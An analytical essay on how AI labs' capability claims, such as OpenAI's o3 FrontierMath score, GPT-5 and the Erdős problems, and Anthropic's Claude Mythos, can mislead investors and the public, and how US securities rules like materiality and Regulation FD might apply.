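Chen had mentioned the settings, and OpenAI's announcement had also included a lower score, of 10% or less, so his statement wasn't a plain lie. The higher score probably came from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI sold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that better scaffolding or a different selection of problems could also explain the difference. The comparison was inexact in any case because both the model and the test had changed since December, as Crouse (2025) explained in *OpenAI's o3*. But few viewers could have worked out from the mention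 of "aggressive" settings that the product would score 10%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released o3 also did significantly worse than the December preview on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model's architecture and training data.

When OpenAI announced its record on FrontierMath, viewers also didn't know that it had funded the benchmark and owned most of it. Fortune reported the funding a month after the livestream. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough about the relationship. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. Viewers therefore couldn't take OpenAI's role into account when judging the record, although its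 access to the solutions doesn't show that it trained o3 on them.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 42% of the benchmark's problems had errors, and that Epoch released a second version on June 12, 2026, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% were therefore both measured on a flawed test, though the flaws can't easily explain the gap between them.

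Commercially available models have since scored far higher than both figures. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set of corrected problems in June 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest set, which is consistent with solving 40 of the set's 41 unpublished problems.

### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that marks each problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as open or solved. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had helped with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the change in wording.

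Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." Within days, Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post had disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it had apologised.

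GPT-5's actual results were still impressive. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI staff and academics, described the searches a month later. The solution to one problem was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which relied on an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found the remark and translated and explained the proofs. In total, it found solutions to ten problems in the literature and partial progress on ten more. It also produced one new idea, which settled an eleventh problem when combined with suggestions from people on Bloom's website.

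The same paper shows that experts with nothing to sell can make Weil's mistake. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 a question that had interested them for years and received an elegant proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5 had reproduced it without naming its source.

Within a few months, models were solving Erdős problems that really were open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) dates the first group of proofs, by GPT-5.2 Pro, to January 2026. Most mathematicians considered these problems easy but neglected, and one had appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Google DeepMind tried 700 problems marked as open and found solutions to 13. Eight of these problems had already been solved in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new, according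 to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

The claim that embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025 would have been unremarkable a year later, because AI models had by then helped solve harder problems. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians verified the argument. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics, found with Claude and released in a form that a computer can check.

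These successes don't show how often the models fail. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." To count the failures too, Bloom chose 68 important open problems in advance, and each of five models had one attempt at each problem with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, at a cost of more than $220,000, Astra solved five in total, including one that Erdős had posed in 1931.

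Astra solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, but it failed on 63 of the 68 problems it was given. A lab that mentions only the successes is telling the truth, but it leaves out the failure rate, which readers need to predict how the model will do on the next problem.

The term "open problem" is also still used loosely. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) identified 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 were still open, 93 were only partly solved, and 36 dated from 2026. The oldest entry in its list of fully solved problems is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Ramanujan proposed in 1913 and Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, so this entry repeats the confusion of October 2025.

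### Where the public underestimates AI

Labs can also lead people to underestimate their models, mostly by saying nothing. Bubeck and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-5 Pro improved a recent result about a standard optimisation method but didn't reach the best possible answer. They add, in a single sentence, that OpenAI's internal models had found the best answer from scratch. The model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture was also internal. Anthropic's partners likewise had Claude Mythos Preview before the public did (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, July 2026).

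Even after release, customers may not get every capability a lab has tested. OpenAI's evaluators found that Astra, without its usual safeguards, could break into hardened web browsers. The version sold at launch refused to write even a demonstration of such an attack.

A customer could fairly say that OpenAI had overstated o3, because the product scored 10% rather than 25%. But the higher score was a useful warning for officials trying to judge the frontier. An official who tested the product in April 2025 and concluded that OpenAI could manage only 10% would have underestimated what the company could do with more computing power.

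Academic research adds to the underestimate. An audit that first appeared in May 2026 measured how far published tests lag behind the best models. The auditors searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 that matched keywords such as "ChatGPT". They used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers reporting tests of a named model on practical tasks, in fields such as medicine, law, education or programming. For 12,668 of these, they compared the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and puts GPT-5 at 150.

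The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, almost a full generation, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put the top three models within four points of each other in September 2026, with Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. In early 2026 the most commonly tested model was still GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 18% of the papers whose full text the auditors could read gave the date of the test. For the rest, the auditors assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Under other assumptions, the median gap ranged from about 4 to 15 points. Among the 746 papers in the comparison that gave a date, the gap was 3.5 points.

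Readers often can't see the lag, because about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A doctor who reads in 2026 that AI is bad at some task may be reading about a model that its maker has since replaced. The auditors found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had used older models than papers with positive ones, so the lag doesn't look like an attempt to make AI seem weak. Academics also leave out test conditions, even when they have no product to promote. Of the papers that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% said whether it was on.

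### How large the errors are, and in which direction

When labs describe a particular achievement, their known errors tend to be overstatements. OpenAI's figure for o3 was about two and a half times the released model's score. Weil described finding an existing proof as discovering a new one. In both cases OpenAI had a real result, but the claim was false because it left out how the result was obtained or what it meant. Later models surpassed both claims, but that didn't help anyone who had relied on them at the time.

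Bloom could correct Weil almost immediately because he ran the list that the claim was about. But outsiders couldn't correct the impression left by the o3 livestream for four months, because only OpenAI had the model.

These episodes can't show how often labs mislead people. Both involve OpenAI, and both are well known because something went wrong. Outsiders can find errors only in claims they can check, so the record leaves out hints and most claims about unreleased models. The evidence does suggest that labs tend to announce their best result and say too little about the conditions, and that some of the resulting impressions are badly wrong. It doesn't establish the broader premise that labs left to themselves will mislead.

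People also underestimate AI, because labs keep strong models private and researchers publish tests of old ones. A duty that begins when a lab makes a claim could have forced OpenAI to explain the 25% in December 2024, but it would not have revealed a stronger model that OpenAI had never mentioned.

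## When a capability claim matters to investors

The central concept in US securities law is material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A fact can be material even if the company has never mentioned it, so the law could in principle cover an unreleased model that a lab has kept secret. Two Supreme Court decisions explain how to recognise material information.

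### Probability and magnitude

TSC v. Northway (1976) arose from a takeover in which a shareholder of TSC Industries complained that the documents for the shareholders' vote left out important facts. A lower court had ruled that a fact was material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this too broad, because managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, because the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

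Basic v. Levinson (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, an industrial company, publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. Some shareholders had sold their shares before the merger became public, and they sued. Basic argued that merger talks don't matter to investors until the two companies agree on the price and structure of the deal. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on how likely the event is and how large it would be for the company as a whole. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who study AI risk weigh probability against magnitude in much the same way.

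Suppose a listed lab is worth $1.5 trillion, and its researchers have a promising result from an unreleased model. They think the result has a one-in-five chance of holding up, which would add 10%, or $150 billion, to the lab's value. The expected gain is $30 billion, or 2% of the lab's value, and a reasonable investor would probably want to know about it. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected gain would be $150 million, or 0.01%, and few investors would care.

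Materiality also depends on the company's size. A one-in-five chance of gaining $150 billion has an expected value of $30 billion, which is only 0.75% of the value of a $4 trillion technology conglomerate, so the same discovery might be material at a specialist lab but not at the conglomerate. The Court gave no percentage at which information becomes material. Investors' existing expectations matter too, because if they already thought the lab had a one-in-ten chance of success, learning that it was one in five would raise their estimate of the expected gain by $15 billion, not $30 billion.

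Readers of the invented timelines post can't make this calculation, because they know neither the result nor the odds. The researcher who wrote it might be able to. The result could therefore be material even though the post is too vague for readers to judge the result's value. But a company can usually stay silent about a material fact until another rule requires disclosure.

### How prices respond to new models

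If investors care about what AI can do, prices should move when they learn more about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked for such movements in US government bonds. Payments on these bonds don't depend on any AI company's profits, so changes in their prices can show what investors expect for the economy as a whole. The first version covered model releases in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

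Long-term bond yields, the annual returns that buyers can expect, fell around the models' release dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on some bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, which would raise the price of a bond that pays out in ten years by about 1%. The falls tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi note that outside experts had early access to some of the models.

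To test whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis 5,000 times with random dates instead of the real ones. They looked at the 15 trading days on each side of a release and corrected for having tested many bonds at once. If releases had no effect, a result this extreme would occur about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

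The study used forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to separate the impressive releases from the disappointing ones. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. This suggests that investors were responding to what the models could do, and not just to the publicity of a launch.

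The sample is still small. More than half of the releases came in 2025, often within weeks of each other, and the result can lose its statistical significance if certain pairs of dates are left out. The fall in yields is also surprising, because people who expect to be richer in future have less reason to save, which should push yields up. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, from the newsletter thetwocents, calls the fall a "puzzle". One possible explanation is that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Another study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

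Bond yields are also a poor guide to whether a fact is material to a particular lab's shareholders. Share prices are more relevant, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 index or in the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. An index can hide large effects if some companies gain while others lose. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared the stock returns of the US companies most and least exposed to AI around 29 frontier releases. The most exposed returned about 1.1 percentage points more over the three trading days centred on the release. Around 36 releases by other AI developers, the difference was about 0.3 points.

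The largest known market movements followed two Chinese releases. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares them. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost 17% of its value in one trading day. R1 was close to the best American models, but investors reacted mainly to its reported cost. Training the underlying model had reportedly cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while a common estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. If good models were that cheap to train, labs might need far fewer chips. DeepSeek had supplied most of the cost figures, and later analyses cast doubt on them.

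Kimi K3, released by Moonshot AI in July 2026, was also close to the frontier but came with no similar promise of low cost. This time Nvidia fell by 4.6%, and two rival Chinese labs, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%), fell the most. Taboga warns against attributing any of these figures to a model alone. Both releases came during earnings season, and a renewed escalation of the war between the US and Iran also affected markets in July 2026.

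In both cases, investors in companies other than the one that released the model lost the most. The same thing happened in the United States in early 2026, when software shares fell repeatedly after Anthropic announced new products. Among the episodes with independent evidence about the model, the largest involved Claude Mythos Preview.

### Claude Mythos, from leak to release

On March 26, 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that nearly 3,000 unpublished files from its website were open to anyone who knew how to look for them. One was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. The draft described the model as "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed public access to the files. A spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a new model with some customers and called it "a step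 change" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*).

By confirming the leak, Anthropic made an explicit capability claim. But "step change" has no agreed meaning, and the company published no test results with the claim. The leaked files also described a private retreat where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities, so they were due to learn more than the public.

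Investors reacted the next day without waiting for evidence. Less than two hours after US markets opened, several cybersecurity companies had lost more than 5% of their value, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*. Analysts at the bank Berenberg doubted that the news justified the drop, because Claude could already help programmers find security flaws.

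Anthropic made its full announcement on April 7. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples that the software's developers had since fixed. These included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

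Anthropic said it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

For many flaws that developers hadn't yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description existed on April 7. This lets a lab commit to a claim without helping criminals. The hash doesn't show how serious the flaw is or whether the model found it without help.

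Also on April 7, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. The public learned of the meeting three days later from Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, then said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting with Canadian banks.

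On April 9, two days after the announcement, software and cybersecurity shares fell sharply even though the wider market rose. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gives the closing prices. Snowflake, which sells data software, lost 11.8%. The table shows the falls for three companies on both days.

| Company | March 27, after the leak (during trading) | April 9, after the announcement (at close) |
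|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Zscaler | 5.6% | 11.4% |

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were partners in the project and had publicly praised it. Other news may have contributed to the falls, since analysts were already divided over whether AI would help or hurt Zscaler.

Critics called the announcement hype. Outsiders couldn't settle the argument, because only organisations Anthropic had approved could run the model. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, took Anthropic's side and accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

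Independent evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute gave the model hacking puzzles and simulated attacks. On expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

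The results supported Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but with limits. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that Mythos Preview scored about the same as its rivals on easier, isolated tasks. The model also failed to complete a second simulated attack. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos completed both simulations in May, the first in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

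The institute hadn't checked Anthropic's figure of thousands of flaws in real software. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The partners have their own reputations to protect, but Anthropic published this total too.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week earlier. Customers could now check many claims about the new class of models, but not the most important one, about cybersecurity, because Fable 5 blocked high-risk requests on that subject and usually passed them to an older, weaker model.

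The episode shows that a capability claim can move share prices before outsiders can check it. This claim was largely accurate, so investors who sold in March weren't necessarily foolish. But Anthropic had no public shareholders at the time, and the people who lost money owned shares in other companies. Even if Anthropic had been listed, it would have judged materiality by what Mythos meant for its own investors, not for CrowdStrike's.

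### Inside information at a lab

Now that Anthropic is listed, its employees may know things about unreleased models that could move its share price. Before the listing, Anthropic considered requiring all its employees to sell shares through preset plans, known as 10b5-1 plans after an SEC rule, according to a Reuters report that cited The Information. An employee sets the timing, amount and price of future sales while they have no inside information, and the sales then follow that schedule whatever the employee learns later.

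Companies typically use such plans only for top executives and some finance and legal staff. Other employees can usually trade for a few weeks after each earnings report, when the public has just learned how the business is doing. This works less well at a lab, where a researcher could see a remarkable test result the day after an earnings report. The proposal suggests that Anthropic saw the risk of insider trading as unusually widespread. It is weak evidence, though, because The Information couldn't establish whether the company had made a decision, and ordinary financial secrets could also have prompted the plan.

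A schedule for selling Anthropic shares wouldn't stop an employee from profiting in other ways. Someone who knew about Mythos in early March could have bet against cybersecurity companies. Employees can also use prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi to bet on when a company will release a model.

Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* describes the first attempts to police bets made with inside knowledge. In May 2026, US authorities charged a Google engineer who had allegedly made about $1.2 million by using confidential data to bet on the company's list of the year's top searches. OpenAI forbids its staff to make bets in which inside knowledge gives them an unfair advantage. Intelligize warns about bets on model releases but gives no example of a lab employee making one. Such bets would also be a problem at private labs, because an employee could profit from a secret release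 date even if the lab had no listed shares.

### Governing AI through company filings

Strauss and colleagues propose using stock market disclosure to govern AI more broadly. They base their proposal on a 2023 SEC rule on cyberattacks. A listed company that suffers a material attack must report it within four business days on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events. The company must also use its annual report, Form 10-K, to describe how it manages cyber risk. Strauss and colleagues argue that the rule has made reports of cyberattacks faster and easier to compare.

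They want similar rules for AI. A company would have to file an 8-K when a failure or change in an AI system had a material effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Examples include a model that misprices loans, a long outage, or the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. The annual report would explain how the company uses AI, who oversees it, what could go wrong and which suppliers it relies on. The SEC would publish guidance on what counts as material and take action against companies that mislead investors.

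To show that current reports are inadequate, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. A language model rated about two-thirds of those with readable text as positive in tone. Most filings concerned business deals and financial matters, and few mentioned safety. This fits the economic theory that companies volunteer good news, although a positive tone doesn't show that a company was hiding a particular problem.

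The proposal would also bring more private companies under these rules. Since 2012, US law has let a company have up to 2,000 shareholders before it must report to the SEC, up from 500. An investment fund with many members can count as a single shareholder, but Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind it. They also suggest requiring companies to report once they have raised $1 billion privately or have 250 shareholders. Anthropic has since listed, but these changes would still matter for OpenAI. Even as a private company, OpenAI has moved other companies' share prices, such as that of the chipmaker AMD after the two announced a partnership.

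Capability claims, however, would not trigger the new 8-K reports. Strauss and colleagues tie the reports to AI's effects on a business because they consider capability thresholds arbitrary. The timelines post would therefore require no report, even if the result behind it were worth $30 billion. OpenAI's o3 score would require one only if the gap between the preview and the product had a material effect on the company. The annual report might give investors a better idea of how a lab tests its models, but it could be months out of date by the time someone hinted at a new model.

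A broader objection is that the materiality test protects investors, while the public may need to know other things. A model that made it easier to build a biological weapon could gravely endanger millions of people and still have little effect on its maker's expected profits. At a company as large as Alphabet, even a serious problem with one model might be too small to be material. The test could also require a company to report a lost contract that has no bearing on public safety.

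In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) reply that the main risks of AI come from companies competing for profit and market share, not from models escaping human control. If so, many of the harms should eventually affect a company's customers, legal costs or earnings. Journalists, auditors and courts can also use what a company tells its investors. Strauss and O'Reilly add that boards and judges already understand materiality, and they concede that "no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk".

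This is a good argument for reporting failures in products that people already use. A bank whose model wrongly rejects thousands of loan applications will probably face complaints and lawsuits, so the harm to the public becomes a cost to the bank. The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. When Bessent and Powell met the banks in April 2026, Mythos hadn't caused an outage or a known loss at Anthropic, so the proposed incident rule would not have required a report even if Anthropic had been publicly listed. US officials could discuss the model's hacking abilities with Anthropic before the announcement because the company had chosen to tell them.

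## Telling some people first: Regulation FD

US companies used to warn favoured analysts and large investors about disappointing earnings before they told everyone else. Those who heard first could sell before the price fell. Insider trading law covered some of these conversations, but it was unclear which, so in August 2000 the SEC adopted Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure". The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which introduced the rule, also describes how analysts who relied on private tips had a reason to write kindly about a company, because the company could leave critical analysts out of the next call.

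### Who may not tell whom

A covered company that privately gives material information to people likely to trade on it must give the same information to the public. Most of the rule's detail concerns who counts as a speaker or a listener.

The rule covers companies that report to the SEC, except foreign governments and most foreign companies. It applies to statements by directors, executives, press and investor relations officers, and any other employees who regularly talk to shareholders or market professionals. Most researchers at a lab don't fall into any of these groups. An executive can't avoid the rule by asking a researcher to pass on the news, because the executive would then be responsible. But if a researcher leaks something in breach of a duty to the company, the company hasn't broken Regulation FD.

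Regulation FD covers what a company tells brokers, investment advisers, fund managers, and shareholders who could be expected to trade on what they hear. The SEC's first draft covered disclosures to anyone outside the company. Companies objected that this would interfere with ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers and regulators, and news organisations objected on behalf of the press. The SEC narrowed the rule, so a chief executive can tell a newspaper about an unreleased model without Regulation FD requiring a public announcement.

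The SEC also refused to write a fixed list of material facts, because the same kind of event can be important at one company and trivial at another. It did name some kinds of events that companies should check carefully, including "new products or discoveries".

### Deadlines, exceptions and penalties

The deadline depends on what the speaker knew. A disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and not yet public. In that case, the company must tell the public at the same time. After an accidental disclosure, it must tell the public "promptly", which means as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 24 hours after a senior official realises what has happened or the start of the next day's trading in New York, whichever comes later.

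Suppose Anthropic's finance chief accidentally tells a fund manager about a remarkable test result and realises the mistake at nine that evening. Anthropic has until nine the next evening to make the result public if this happens on a Tuesday, or until the market opens on Monday if it happens on a Friday.

The company can file a Form 8-K or use another method reasonably designed to reach the public broadly. It has to publish the information it shared privately, but not the evidence for it. If a chief executive privately told a hedge fund that the next model was astonishing, the company would at most have to repeat that claim publicly.

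The current text is in the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It has three exceptions:

- people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, bankers and accountants
- anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential
- most communications made as part of a registered sale of shares, such as the presentations to investors before a large offering.

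Someone who promises confidentiality and then trades on the information may still be guilty of insider trading. The original rule also exempted credit rating agencies, but Congress told the SEC to remove that exemption, and it did so in 2010.

Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD. Shareholders can't sue a company just because it failed to make a disclosure the rule required, though they can still sue over fraud. The SEC limited liability in this way because critics had warned of a "chilling effect", in which companies unsure of what was material would stop talking informally to anyone. For the same reason, a mistake about whether something was material violates the rule only if it was reckless. The SEC added that an executive who answers an unexpected question deserves more leeway than one who reads a prepared statement.

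As of July 2026, the wording of the basic rule had not changed since 2011. The SEC has proposed loosening other disclosure rules. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) lists proposals to overhaul company reporting and to rescind the climate disclosure rules. In November, the SEC proposed simplifying what companies must disclose about executives' pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

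The most relevant proposal would let companies report earnings every six months instead of every three, as described in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (2026). If a listed lab did this, its executives would know things for longer before investors learned them, and Regulation FD would matter more.

### Hints in private

Regulation FD covers private hints. The SEC gave the example of an analyst who asks a company whether an earnings forecast is about right. An executive who signals that it is too low has probably broken the rule, whether the message is explicit or comes through "indirect 'guidance,' the meaning of which is apparent though implied". A company also can't split a material fact into harmless-looking pieces and give them to an analyst one at a time. But an analyst may combine genuinely minor facts into an important conclusion,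 and the company doesn't then have to make a public announcement.

Even repeating an old statement can convey something new. The SEC's staff advise that a company may privately confirm a forecast it has already published if the confirmation adds nothing material. Whether it does may depend on how much time has passed since the forecast. If a lab said in January that it would release a much stronger model by the summer, an investor privately told "we're still on track" a week later would learn very little, but one told the same thing in June might learn a great deal.

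The SEC has punished some very indirect hints. In 2003, it accused Richard Kogan, the former chief executive of the drug maker Schering-Plough, of conveying bad news at private meetings through "a combination of spoken language, tone, emphasis, and demeanor". The company paid $1 million and Kogan paid $50,000. In 2010, Office Depot paid $1 million over calls to analysts whose earnings forecasts were too high. The callers mentioned that similar companies had recently complained about the economy and reminded the analysts of Office Depot's own earlier warnings, but never said the forecasts were too high. The analysts lowered their forecasts in response. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the SEC's reading of the rule was right.

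A court examined Regulation FD in SEC v. Siebel Systems (2005). In April 2003, the finance chief of Siebel, a software company, told investors at a private meeting and a private dinner that business activity was "good" or "better" and that the pipeline of possible sales was growing. The share price rose about 8% the next day. The SEC compared his statements with the chief executive's recent public ones, down to the tense of the verbs, and argued that the finance chief had been more optimistic.

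The judge dismissed the case because Siebel had already published the substance of what the finance chief said, and Regulation FD doesn't require executives to repeat public statements word for word. The judge thought the SEC's approach would force managers to become "linguistic experts". Executives could give an optimistic or pessimistic general impression if they based it on public information.

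Vague remarks can still be risky. Siebel won largely because investors could already have learned the same things from its public statements. A lab executive who sounds delighted about an unreleased model may be conveying a result that nobody outside the lab has heard of. The ruling also came from a single trial court. In 2022, another judge in the same district refused to throw out a case against AT&T, whose staff had called about 20 analysts to talk down their revenue forecasts. AT&T then settled for $6.25 million, which was the largest penalty under the rule at the time but would be a very small sum for a lab worth more than a trillion dollars.

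### Posts on a chief executive's account

The SEC has sometimes treated even a post that anyone can read as selective disclosure. In July 2012, Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours in June. The page had over 200,000 followers, but Netflix hadn't told investors to look there for company news and didn't issue a press release. The shares had already been rising that day, and they went from $70.45 when Hastings posted to $81.72 at the end of the next trading day.

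The SEC investigated and decided not to bring a case. In a 2013 report, it said companies could announce news on social media if they had first told investors which accounts to follow. An executive's personal page was unlikely to qualify without such notice, however many followers it had.

The SEC did act against DraftKings, a betting company. In July 2023, DraftKings' public relations firm posted on the chief executive's personal X and LinkedIn accounts that the company was still seeing "really strong growth" in states where it already operated. DraftKings had the posts taken down within about half an hour. But it hadn't named either account as a source of company news, and it didn't tell everyone else until its earnings report a week later. In 2024 it paid $200,000 to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

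"Really strong growth" is hardly more precise than what Siebel's finance chief said. The main difference is that DraftKings hadn't yet published its results for the quarter. The outcome is still odd, because deleting the posts made the disclosure more selective by reducing the number of people who saw them.

Companies can avoid this problem by naming their accounts in advance. Tesla named Elon Musk's account as well as its own in 2013. SpaceX, Musk's other listed company, filed a *Form 8-K* (2026) the day its offering closed, telling investors to watch its website and the @SpaceX account on X. The filing doesn't mention Musk's account. The company also said it wouldn't use newswires, a departure from standard practice according to Roy and Singh's *SpaceX to release results on website, X only, bypassing wire services* (2026).

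24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026) quotes SpaceX's warning that Musk's statements could affect its share price. Campbell's *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* reports that, before the listing, Musk posted details of SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic that weren't in the prospectus. If he now posted a material result from an unreleased Grok model only on his own account, the SEC could make the same argument it made against DraftKings. SpaceX could reply that a post by Musk reaches the whole market within minutes, but no court has ruled on that argument.

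### How the rule changed what companies say

Regulation FD's effects are hard to measure because it took effect for all covered companies on the same day, October 23, 2000. Technology shares were collapsing at the time, and US exchanges were switching from fractions to decimal prices. Anyone who simply compared the periods before and after the rule could easily mistake the effects of either event for effects of the rule.

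The clearest change was in how much analysts' reports moved share prices. Gintschel and Markov's *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (2004) found that the average price movement after an analyst's forecast or recommendation was 28% smaller once the rule was in force, as one would expect if analysts had lost private tips. Francis, Nanda and Wang (2006) compared American companies with foreign companies that have shares in the US, which the rule exempts, and found that analysts' reports on the American companies became less informative relative to reports on the foreign ones. But price volatility and trading volume changed no more at the American companies than at the foreign ones, so the rule probably didn't cause the general turbulence that some people had blamed on it.

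In *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003) found that companies published substantially more forward-looking statements about earnings in the first three quarters under the rule than in the same quarters a year earlier, although critics had predicted that companies would say less. Analysts' forecasts were no less accurate. However, in a 2001 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute, a trade association, 24% of companies said they were giving out less information than before, 48% about the same amount and 28% more.

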